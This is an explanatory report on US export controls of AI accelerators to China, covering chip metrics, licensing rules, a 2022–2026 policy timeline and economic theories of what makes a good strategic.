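# Whether AI is strategic enough to restrict its sale to a rival

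## AI chips, export licences and the positions in the dispute

The United States limits which AI chips its companies may sell to China. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and Chinese firms want them for building and running AI. Since October 2022, companies have needed a government licence to sell the most capable chips to Chinese customers, and Washington has since tightened that requirement, relaxed it and tightened it again. The underlying disagreement is about AI itself. Some people think it matters so much to the balance of power between states that a country should refuse to sell a rival the means of producing it, while others think a country does better by selling.

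Nvidia, the main supplier, sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That share follows four years of restrictions, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese firms would buy in an open market.

### What an accelerator does

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with an input. Answering one question takes billions or trillions of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these at a time, while an AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. Many people call these chips GPUs, after the graphics processors from which Nvidia's designs descend. "Compute"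 is the usual word for the amount of calculation available for this work.

Companies use the chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, software feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. Each answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the costs add up across users and queries, and a popular service can end up spending more on inference than it spent on training. A company short of chips may have to choose between training a better model and serving the one it has.

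A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read its memory) as well as its arithmetic speed. A language model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read all the parameters about 48 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators can use each read to serve many users at once, but memory bandwidth still determines much of the cost of inference.

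Training puts more strain on the network. Engineers divide a large run among thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results at every step, and the arithmetic units can sit idle while the results travel. The first US controls were therefore based on a chip's communication speed as well as its calculating speed. Nvidia then brought out the A800 for Chinese buyers, a version of its A100 that calculates at the same speed but exchanges data with other chips one third more slowly.

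Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design accelerators but own no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes their leading chips. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series, and its main domestic manufacturer is SMIC. Nvidia's product generations run from Hopper (which includes the H100, H200 and H20) to Blackwell to Rubin. The H200, the best chip that the US government has let Nvidia sell to China since the controls took effect, is two generations behind Rubin, as The Straits Times noted in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

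### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs roughly half as many 16-bit operations, so the product is almost the same. The formula multiplies by the bit length so that a designer cannot change the score much by quoting the speed in a different format. If the products differ between formats, the highest one counts. A multiplication and its accompanying addition count as two operations, and the formula ignores the higher speeds that makers advertise for data with many zeros, some of which a chip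 can skip.

Nvidia's specifications for three Hopper chips show what the measure captures and misses. The last column uses the 70-gigabyte model from the example above.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Reads of the model per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H100 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 48 |
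| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 69 |

The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster. It is weak for training but respectable for inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but can serve a model of this size to a single user over 40% faster. Claims that an export chip is "a fraction as powerful" as another need the same care, because the fraction depends on what the chip is used for.

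### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission to ship a particular good to a particular customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps the list of goods that may need one. Before exporting a chip, a company checks how the list classifies it, which country it is going to, who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use it. If any of these means the chip needs a licence, the company applies to the bureau, which can grant the licence, refuse it or grant it with conditions.

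Nvidia needs an export licence to ship an H200 to a Chinese company, as Reuters explained in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. In November 2026, a House committee released licensing data showing approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. Approved chips may not have been shipped, so this number is the most that could have been legally delivered under those licences.

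The bureau also decides in advance whether to presume approval, presume refusal, or judge each application on its own facts. Changing that policy can open a market while the chip stays on the list. For example, Washington moved to individual review of H200 applications in January 2026, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block chip exports without a vote in Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to the rules.

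American export controls cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can control a processor that TSMC produces in Taiwan. The controls can still apply when a chip is resold. Since 2023 they have also covered sales outside China to companies headquartered there.

Renting was harder to regulate because a Chinese firm can use chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Lawyers call this remote access, and the bureau had earlier advised that providing such computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, The Straits Times reported in *Jensen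 Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*. In November 2026 the bureau began requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, by a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA repeated in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the formula above gives nearly the same answer.

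Commerce handles these chips, rather than the officials who license arms exports, because accelerators are dual-use goods, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The same rack of H200s can rank videos for a social media company or train a model that helps to plan cyberattacks. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), distinguishes between uses. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social networks choose what to show people, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. Its reasons for restricting the rest include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official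 term.) The passage describes what advanced models can support, which is a weaker claim than saying that China has used them for these purposes. Lorries and satellite receivers also have military uses, but few people would call every dual-use good strategic, in the sense of weighing heavily on the balance of power.

### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China.
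- October 2023: Washington extends the controls to chips that designers had engineered to fall just below the first thresholds.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce.
- April 2025: The Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.
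- July 2025: Nvidia announces that the government has promised it H20 licences.
- December 2025: President Trump says that he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department adopts individual review for H200 applications.
- 15 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security announces the remote-access rule, which takes effect on 19 November.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China.
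- 3 December 2026: Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott clears the way for three export-control bills to join the annual defence bill.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), finds a clear but uneven long-term trend towards wider controls. This describes what the rules cover better than how strict they are. For chips a generation or two behind the best, policy moved towards allowing sales in July 2025 and again that December, until the events of November 2026 reversed it.

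Nvidia's halt is also hard to interpret. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason for it, and the licences came from the same government that had just issued the new rule. The halt may reflect political caution, a change of commercial judgment or something else, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a ban. The three bills had not become law by 4 December, and the defence bill that was to carry them still had to pass. However, Eastland pointed out in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

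### Three positions

Supporters of free sale argue that AI is not strategic and that its chips should be sold like other goods. They say a licence requirement costs American companies revenue without improving security enough to justify the loss.

Few people in the dispute fully hold the view that AI chips are like any other merchandise, fewer than critics of chip sales tend to suggest. Jensen Huang argued for sales to China for years as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he left on 12 November 2026 and regained on 23 November, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). But he based his case on American advantage. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", in an interview that Technopolis News quoted in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He would have had less need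 of that argument if he had seen AI chips as ordinary merchandise. In practice Nvidia did press for something closer to free sale, and once sought permission to export Blackwell chips as well. By early December 2026 Huang was telling senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Nvidia had signalled that it was open to limits on sales to US adversaries. Both were under heavy pressure from Congress, so these statements are weak evidence of what the company would choose without that pressure.

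Supporters of the managed-sale position accept that AI is strategic, but think that selling a rival some chips, usually not the best, helps the seller stay ahead. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that a shortage of chips would push China to invest more in its own and eventually strengthen Huawei abroad. It recommends selling chips that are "highly capable (though not the most capable)". US policy after December 2025 took a similar approach, allowing licences for the H200 but barring sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips.

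The denial position holds that advanced AI may be decisive enough to let one state prevail over its rivals, and that a rival should be refused the chips it needs. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports a policy close to this. Eastland quotes her as saying, "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China." But a politician could oppose the sales without expecting AI to be decisive, on the grounds that they would help China's armed forces in ordinary ways. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican and Warren's ally on the new bills, earlier sponsored the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over China in buying AI chips. China's supply would then have depended on how many chips Nvidia could make.

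## What makes a good strategic

For most of the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of "strategic" goods without telling the public what the word covered. In 1950 the United States and several West European countries set up CoCom, a committee that kept common lists of goods its members would not sell to communist states. The lists covered weapons, nuclear goods, and a looser group of strategic goods with both military and civilian uses. Kierzkowski (1988), in *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*, found no detailed public account of what belonged in that looser group, though about 80% of it seemed to be electronics. The treaty that then governed world trade was no more precise. It let members set aside its rules to protect "essential security interests" and judge for themselves when those interests were at stake.

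When "strategic" is loosely defined, governments tend to apply it to more and more goods, because almost anything a country buys can help it fight. Førland (1991) recalls in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* that in both world wars governments began by listing particular goods as contraband and ended by embargoing nearly everything. During the Korean War, according to the historian Alan Dobson, the US Commerce Department came to treat every good as strategic and argued for a complete embargo, regardless of the consequences for the West. The political scientist David Baldwin complained in 1985 that people widely misunderstood the concept, and his complaint still largely holds. The Hoover Institution recently wrote that "if everything is critical, nothing is", referring to the many goods that allied governments call critical.

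### Military use, substitutes and market power

The simplest test is military usefulness. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, associate it with the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1958. The test is broad enough to include army boots as well as AI accelerators.

The test also misses an indirect route to military power. A country that imports a civilian good can move the workers and factories that would have made it into arms production. Førland describes a definition that accounts for this, under which a good is strategic for a country that needs it for its strategy and makes it inefficiently at home. Whether a good is strategic then depends on the buyer. Kierzkowski relates that when the United States tried to stop equipment sales for a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, the French trade minister, Michel Jobert, replied that Washington could start by withholding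 eight million tons of grain. Americans had little reason to think of their wheat as strategic, but Soviet farms were inefficient, so each imported ton freed labour and money for other uses.

Osgood in 1957, and Ripsman and Blanchard in 1996, held instead that a good is strategic if a country needs it and has no substitute for it. This is closer to how people talk about AI chips today, but the economist Mancur Olson raised a serious difficulty with it in the early 1960s. He thought it was a mistake to look for essential goods at all, writing that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury".

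*Economic warfare and Mançur Olson* (Harrison, 2022) retells Olson's wartime evidence. Allied economists had identified ball bearings as essential to German arms production. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that provided about half of Germany's capacity. The observed effect on war production was close to zero. Much German machinery used ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so manufacturers switched and kept the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them. They also rebuilt capacity at dispersed sites. Similarly, Britain had relied on foreign sources for nearly two thirds of its calories, and by 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, but calories per person stayed roughly constant.

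Applied to chips, Olson's argument means that a Chinese company that loses a shipment of H200s can take accelerators from its least valuable project rather than give up its most valuable one. The remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems allows this kind of substitution, because a firm that rents foreign chips to recommend videos can use its chips at home for training. But Olson thought substitution worked best in rich economies, which have many inessential uses to cut, and where some of the supply still got through. Germany reached the limit of substitution in 1944. It was already making synthetic oil to replace imports, and after it lost access to Romania's oilfields and Allied bombers repeatedly hit the synthetic plants, its oil supply fell permanently below consumption.

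Economists also use "strategic" in a non-military sense, to describe moves and countermoves between competitors in an industry with room for only a few firms. Paul Krugman set out this strategic trade theory in 1986. Suppose that an American and a European company are each deciding whether to develop an airliner. A company that has the market to itself earns $100 million, but if both go ahead, each loses $10 million. If the European government promises its company $20 million to proceed, that company profits whatever its competitor does. The American company can now expect only a loss, so it stays out. Europe gains a $100 million profit for a $20 million subsidy.

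People who agree that chips are strategic can still want opposite policies. A government that considers chips strategic in Krugman's sense will want its companies to sell more of them abroad, while one that is thinking of their military usefulness may want its companies to sell fewer.

### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Ding and Dafoe tried to bring these ideas together. Their paper first appeared in January 2020 and reached its latest version in May 2021. They start from the question of which assets need the attention of the highest levels of the state, and they answer it with a formula:

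strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is an effect on others that buyers and sellers leave out of their own calculations. For example, a company that closes its last domestic factory counts its own savings but has no reason to count the risk to the country's air force. Nationalization here means the degree to which the external effects stay within one country, so that it gains on its rivals, instead of spreading abroad. It does not mean state ownership. If an asset scores high on all three, it matters, buyers and sellers will handle it badly, and their doing so will change the country's position against its rivals.

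The formula multiplies the factors because an asset can be non-strategic for any one of three reasons. The invented scores below, each between 0 and 1, show how much this matters.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Basic science | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Aircraft engines | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.34 |
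| Oil, for an importer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.38 |

The four assets get similar totals when their factor scores are added, but multiplying the scores puts oil about five times as high as machine guns, because a single low factor pulls down the whole product. Multiplying also keeps the ranking from depending on the scale chosen for externalities, which have no natural unit. If an analyst doubled every externality score, all the products would double and keep their order. In a sum, the same change would give externalities more weight and could reorder the list.

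Ding and Dafoe then describe three ways in which an asset can come to have large external effects that favour one country:

- The cumulative logic applies where an early lead makes later leads easier. Costs fall with scale, engineers learn from each generation of a product, and newcomers face a high price of entry.
- The infrastructure logic applies where an asset raises productivity across much of the economy or the armed forces, as electricity did. Its maker collects only a small part of the benefit.
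- The dependency logic applies where a country relies on foreign suppliers who could cut it off and whom it could not quickly replace.

### From machine guns to machine tools

Military importance alone does not make a good strategic. An army needs machine guns, for example, but it knows what they are worth to it, pays for them from its own budget and can usually find several manufacturers. It can secure its own supply, so national leaders have little reason to intervene.

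Basic science matters a great deal in the long run, and companies underinvest in it because they can capture only a fraction of its value, which is a good reason for public funding. But scientists publish their results, and a rival's engineers can read them as soon as anyone else, so the benefit does little to shift the balance between countries.

Oil scores high on all three factors for a country that imports it. Drivers and refineries buy from whoever is cheapest, without allowing for the danger that a foreign supplier will cut off the whole country in a crisis. How the country uses the commodity also matters. In a summary of the paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Connor Wright contrasts oil that fuels a navy with cotton that goes into expensive clothes. An asset's score also depends on the country and the time. A country with large oilfields of its own has much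 less reason to worry.

Aircraft engines illustrate the cumulative logic. Few companies can build a modern jet engine. Each generation takes years to develop, draws on experience with the previous one and relies on earlier sales for funding. Much of the knowledge stays with the workforce, so it does not spread abroad the way a scientific paper does. A country that gives up its engine industry may spend decades rebuilding it.

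Ding and Dafoe also think the United States misidentified machine tools as a strategic asset in 1986, when the Reagan administration persuaded foreign suppliers, chiefly Japan, to limit their sales to the American market. Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, including parts for weapons, so they were important, but the other factors look weaker. American manufacturers could buy from several friendly countries, and machine tools keep working for years after deliveries stop, which gives a country time to respond. The restraints also made the tools more expensive or scarcer for the American factories that used them. A government that asks only whether the armed forces need something will often make this kind of mistake.

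### Weaknesses of the framework

The formula ranks assets but does not define how high one must rank to count as strategic. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that the cut-offs are unclear. This matters more to an official deciding whether a chip needs a licence than to someone deciding which of ten industries to study first, because export rules need a number, such as a TPP threshold.

The three quantities are also hard to measure. If an analyst were wrong by a factor of two about each, the product could be eight times too high or too low, enough to make a machine gun score like oil in the table above. Most disputes about AI involve larger uncertainties. The formula is more useful for finding out which factor people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

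Olson's objection applies here too. A score for "oil" or "chips" averages over uses that differ enormously in value, but a country that loses part of its supply gives up the least valuable uses. Anyone applying the formula to a trade restriction should therefore score the uses that the restriction would end.

The framework seems to have attracted little published criticism, and its summaries can mislead. *The State of AI Ethics Report* describes the externalities as positive, such as new knowledge that spreads to other firms. That fits the infrastructure logic but leaves out most of the dependency logic, which concerns a negative externality. Companies that buy the cheapest foreign supply expose their country to a cut-off without paying for the risk.

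The formula has not become a common standard either. *Critical Conditions* (Freymann et al., 2026) finds that allied governments still call too many things critical and work at cross-purposes. It proposes its own four-layer rubric for dependencies on China: where production takes place, how much a country depends on that production directly, how much it depends on it through other goods, and how well the country could adapt. The paper applies the rubric to gallium, copper and LOGINK, a Chinese logistics data platform. The last layer makes explicit the question that Olson thought decisive. Officials in Beijing could apply the same rubric to China's reliance on Nvidia.

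### Chips, equipment, weights and services

Wright concluded from Ding and Dafoe's paper that AI "is not as strategic as you may think". That was reasonable in 2021, when companies published much of their best research and the large commercial chatbots did not yet exist, but it is a weak guide to the situation in 2026. "AI" also covers several goods that differ widely in how strategic they are, and only some of them need an export licence.

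Ding and Dafoe's own analysis bears most directly on the present dispute in the case of chipmaking equipment. They argue that withholding the machines holds back a rival's chip industry, but also reduces the sales that help toolmakers fund research and gives the rival a stronger reason to develop its own machines. The structure of that argument still holds, though China's toolmakers have now had four years of extra incentive since the controls began. The externality is probably larger than for chips, since one machine goes on producing processors for years. Nationalization is the weak point for Washington because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important tools, so an American restriction depends heavily on other governments.

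The judgements below about chips, weights and services are this report's own, made by applying Ding and Dafoe's factors to conditions in late 2026.

Accelerators score fairly high on externality. The price of an H200 reflects what the chip is worth to its buyer, and neither Nvidia nor the buyer has to pay for any harm to American security. The benefit of a chip also stays with its user more than the benefit of a published discovery does, because a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. Renting chips abroad weakens this effect. Nvidia's position illustrates the cumulative logic, since sales of one generation of chips pay for the next. The importance of the chips is harder to judge because it depends on what advanced AI can do for a state, which is where the free-sale and denial positions disagree most.

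Model weights are a model's trained parameters. Producing them takes a great deal of compute, but copying them takes almost none. If a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, they resemble basic science in that they may be very important and have wide benefits, but are available to every rival at once. If the developer keeps them secret, the advantage stays in the country unless someone steals the file. In 2021 it made sense to think of AI models largely as part of an open research culture. Leading American developers now keep the weights of their best models secret, which has raised those models' nationalization score without any government decision. Once weights are public, however, an export licence is of little use because nobody can recall the copies.

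AI services are different again, because the customer never holds the asset. A company that sells answers from its model keeps the weights on its own computers and can close an account in seconds. Kierzkowski saw the importance of such arrangements in the 1980s. Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texan company, had a contract to supply 21 compressors for the Soviet pipeline. The American government told it to stop, and the French government told it to continue. The American government finally stopped the subsidiary by ordering its parent to cut off the technical data the parent had been sending continuously by telephone and satellite. Kierzkowski concluded that the idea of strategic trade had to include services, because design and data processing could be impossible to replace and could now be supplied from another continent.

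The comparison with AI has limits. Dresser France was an American-owned firm in an allied country, and its work depended on its parent's data. A Chinese customer that loses access to an American model may be able to switch to a Chinese one, and may already have trained its own model on the American model's answers. Even so, a seller keeps more control over a service than over a chip, so someone could consistently favour selling China the service but not the hardware.

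### Why a strategic good may still be worth selling

Ding and Dafoe try to identify what deserves a government's attention, which is a separate question from what the government should do about it. Refusing to sell is one of many options. The government could also subsidise production, build a stockpile, guard the technology against theft or help its companies export. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, distinguishes four approaches to trade controls alone. A country can try to keep a technological monopoly by denying access on its own. It can transfer technology to its allies to strengthen them against adversaries. The countries that possess a dangerous technology can agree on what is safe to sell and to whom. Or suppliers and buyers can trade under rules they all accept. American chip policy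 has mostly combined the first two.

Cumulative advantage is often a reason to sell. If costs fall with scale and each generation funds the next, losing a customer weakens the company that the country is counting on, and the customer's money may go to a competitor that needs it more. Much of the managed-sale position rests on this reasoning. But losing the 2% of revenue that Nvidia recently earned from licensed sales to China would hardly slow its research, so the argument depends on the far larger market that freer sales might open.

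Selling chips to China feeds two cumulative processes. The revenue strengthens the American chip industry, while the chips may help a Chinese developer build better models, attract more users and learn from serving them. Whether the sale helps the United States overall depends on whether the lead in chips or the lead in AI models matters more, and on which is harder to recover. Supporters of managed sale tend to focus on the chip industry and supporters of denial on the models, so both can appeal to the same cumulative logic and reach opposite conclusions.

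Dependence can also be a reason to keep selling to a rival, because it gives the supplier influence. A rival that relies on American chips has something to lose in a confrontation and less reason to pay for a domestic industry. The supplier loses this influence if it stops selling. An article in War on the Rocks, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, reports research in which trade still deterred military conflict when the goods sat at irreplaceable points in the production chain, and gives the worldwide production network behind TSMC as an example. This is some indirect support for interdependence, but the finding concerns whole production networks, and a country can be part of one without buying the best accelerators. The article also acknowledges that the mechanism has some of the same weaknesses as economic integration in general.

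The infrastructure logic is perhaps the framework's best argument for restriction, and it applies even if AI is not a weapon. If AI raises productivity across an economy, much of the gain arises where people use the chips, and the seller receives only their price. A country that sells chips to a rival may therefore be giving it more value than it is paid for.

### What an embargo has to assume

To get from "this good is strategic" to "do not sell it", a government needs at least three further premises: the sale adds to the rival's power, the rival cannot replace the good, and the harm exceeds what the seller gains. A little algebra shows how they fit together. For each chip refused, let

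- *g* be the seller's gain from selling it,
- *h* be the harm to the seller's country if the rival has one more chip,
- *r* be the share of refused chips that the rival replaces, and
- *c* be the value to the seller's country of the extra trouble and expense that each replacement causes the rival.

Selling brings the seller's country *g* − *h*. After a refusal the rival still obtains *r* chips for every one refused, so the result is *rc* − *rh*. Refusing is better when

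(1 − *r*)*h* + *rc* > *g*

If the rival replaces 80% of the chips at no extra cost, refusal is worthwhile only when the harm from a chip is more than five times the seller's gain. If each replacement also costs the rival something worth a quarter of *g* to the seller's country, the threshold falls to four times. The share replaced can also rise above one, which makes the first part of the sum negative. In these terms, the danger behind the Brookings warning about Huawei is that China eventually makes more chips than it lost.

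Countries at war have not always acted on the premise that a sale adds to the rival's power. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* reports that Britain traded with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the First World War ended, and that at the start of the war it restricted only 20% of the goods it eventually kept from them. The paper's explanation is that goods take different lengths of time to turn into military strength, so a country can safely sell an enemy something that will not help before the war is over. With AI chips, the delay has two parts. A company can start using a new chip within weeks, but an army may need years to adopt the AI systems built with it. Someone who expects a crisis over Taiwan next year should therefore worry about different sales from someone who expects a long technological contest.

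Past embargoes cast doubt on the premise that a rival cannot replace what it loses. Strange (1958), in *The Strategic Trade Embargoes*, argued for a reassessment of the Western embargo after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, because the restrictions had plainly not stopped Soviet technical progress. Her example proves less than it seems to, since a country can launch a satellite and still be behind in other fields where imports would have helped. Broadberry and Harrison, in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, look at three centuries and find that the targets regularly adapted, sometimes before the measures had any effect, which weakened them. But adapting was costly, and they do not regard the original measures as unimportant. The algebra allows for this through *c*, since an embargo that the rival largely evades can still be worth something if evasion is expensive enough. Kierzkowski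 adds that the rival also loses time. A buyer who loses one of many suppliers can turn to another almost at once, but where only one or two companies can make the product, the buyer also has to wait the years it takes to build an industry.

The comparison of harm with gain is the hardest of the three to test. Nvidia can estimate what a sale is worth to it, but the harm from a slightly stronger rival has no market price. The IMF (2026) says more generally that many geopolitical goals are difficult even to think of in monetary terms. A full estimate of harm would also have to include the rival's reaction, which may be military, as Japan's was to the American oil embargo. In practice, people's estimates depend on how they see AI. Someone who thinks it could decide the balance of power will set *h* so high that refusing to sell is worthwhile even if China replaces nearly every chip. If they see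 it as ordinary business software, they will set *h* close to zero, and then even a complete embargo with no leaks would cost the seller more than it was worth.

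## The case that AI is an ordinary commercial technology

A government has little reason to refuse a sale if one more chip in a rival's hands would do its own country almost no harm. Supporters of free sale think this is true of AI chips, and they rely on three claims about AI:

- AI is general-purpose computing. An accelerator is a fast computer, and "AI" is a new name for some of what computers do.
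- A country benefits from AI mainly by using it widely. Owning the best model matters much less.
- No short period decides the outcome. A country that is a year behind now can still do well over twenty years.

Supporters of this view conclude that the United States should sell accelerators to China the way it sells processors and memory. But a technology can be general-purpose, widely used and slow to spread, and still make a rival much stronger. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the extra chips would strengthen China too little to worry about, which they discuss much less.

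### Who argues for free sale

The fullest statement of this case is probably an article that the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published in May 2026. The group thinks the Biden administration based its chip policy on a mistaken belief that superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) was imminent and, like the atomic bomb, would let whoever built it first dominate the world. The group argues that AI development has no such finish line, and that chips get faster only in small steps that take more and more energy. It calls restrictions on America's own industry "a form of unilateral disarmament".

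The article cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, and that of the Chinese companies they targeted by $18 billion. But share prices are a poor test of a security policy because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. A control could cost American shareholders more than Chinese ones and still be worthwhile for its security benefits.

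In response to the military argument, the group cites the war in Iran, where the United States had faster chips, better aircraft and better intelligence but could not make the government surrender or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. It doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war with China. This is a fair warning that technical superiority doesn't guarantee victory, but a lead that doesn't decide a war can still affect how much each side loses.

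Even this article is partly about American power. It calls for American companies to dominate world markets, which would be a strange goal if AI had no strategic importance. It comes closest to supporting free sale by never proposing to keep the best chips in the United States.

Other supporters make exceptions. The economist Stephen Moore (2026) accepts that export controls sometimes make sense for national security, but in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* he writes "let our products be sold around the world" and puts the cost of the controls at $50 billion a year in lost sales. He compares AI developers who lobby for controls, Anthropic above all, to an American airline that asks Washington to stop Boeing from selling aircraft to a foreign carrier. The comparison works only if the harm from foreign sales is commercial, and an official who worries about cyberattacks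 isn't protecting anyone's market share.

Phil Kerpen, in The Washington Times, calls export controls "sanctions on ourselves". But he also argues for managed sale, saying that legal sales of older chips would do more to keep the most advanced ones from reaching Chinese buyers than a ban that sends those buyers to smugglers. Moore and Kerpen both belong to the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, so their articles are not independent opinions.

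The ordinary-goods view also has a legal version. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that commercial or dual-use AI models and chips fall outside the security exception in the GATT, the world trade treaty. If they are right, the controls may break trade law, though that would not make the sales safe.

### Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel

Jensen Huang made his best-known defence of selling to China in April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about it for more than half an hour in *Jensen Huang*. Patel said he was undecided and liked to argue against his guests. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious ones in widely used software.

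Patel argued that American developers reached this ability first because they had more compute, and that the lead gave American companies time to repair their software. With more chips, a Chinese developer might have got there first. It could also have run far more copies of the model as automated hackers, which would have increased the danger.

Huang replied that Patel "might as well say it to microprocessors and DRAMs", and to electricity. (DRAM is the working memory in ordinary computers.) He was close to the free-sale position here, and also when he called a comparison between chips and enriched uranium "a lousy analogy" and when he said that the applications people build with AI matter more than the models.

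But he also said several things that a supporter of free sale would have no reason to say, and that people don't usually say about DRAM. He wanted the United States to get the best technology first and to have the most of it, and he said that Nvidia gives American AI labs the first chance to buy its newest chips. He agreed that it would be bad if Chinese companies were first to build the next Mythos. He also denied that anyone was proposing to ship everything to China at all times ("nobody's advocating all or nothing").

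Huang's case for selling depended on other claims: that China already has enough compute for the dangers Patel described, that Huawei grows when Nvidia is absent, and that the world's developers should build on American technology. All three claims could be true of a highly strategic good.

Patel and Huang came closest to their real disagreement when Patel said he was assuming only that any extra compute helps a developer train a better model, not that there was some critical threshold. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements can be true, so the question is which effect is larger. Patel later asked Huang whether he accepted that selling had a potential downside, and Huang answered by describing the downside of not selling.

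### Processors and memory

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech makes the most radical version of the claim that AI is just computing. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern and sees instead a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. His later paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, describes AI as a general function of that system, present in primitive forms since the 1950s. On this view, a government that tries to control AI ends up trying to control computing.

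Nvidia's chips have uses besides AI. Huang told Patel that customers also use them for molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and data processing. Patel replied that Nvidia doesn't make $60 billion a quarter from pharmaceuticals and quantum research. An export rule for accelerators will occasionally block scientific work such as chemistry, but nearly all the revenue comes from AI.

Mueller may well be right about the history, but a product's origins matter less for export policy than what it can do now, who can make it, and whether officials can tell it apart from harmless goods. Ballistic missiles descend from fireworks, for example, and no country sells the two under the same rules. Accelerators are easier to tell apart from harmless goods than most products are, since an H200 scores far higher than an office computer on a formula like TPP.

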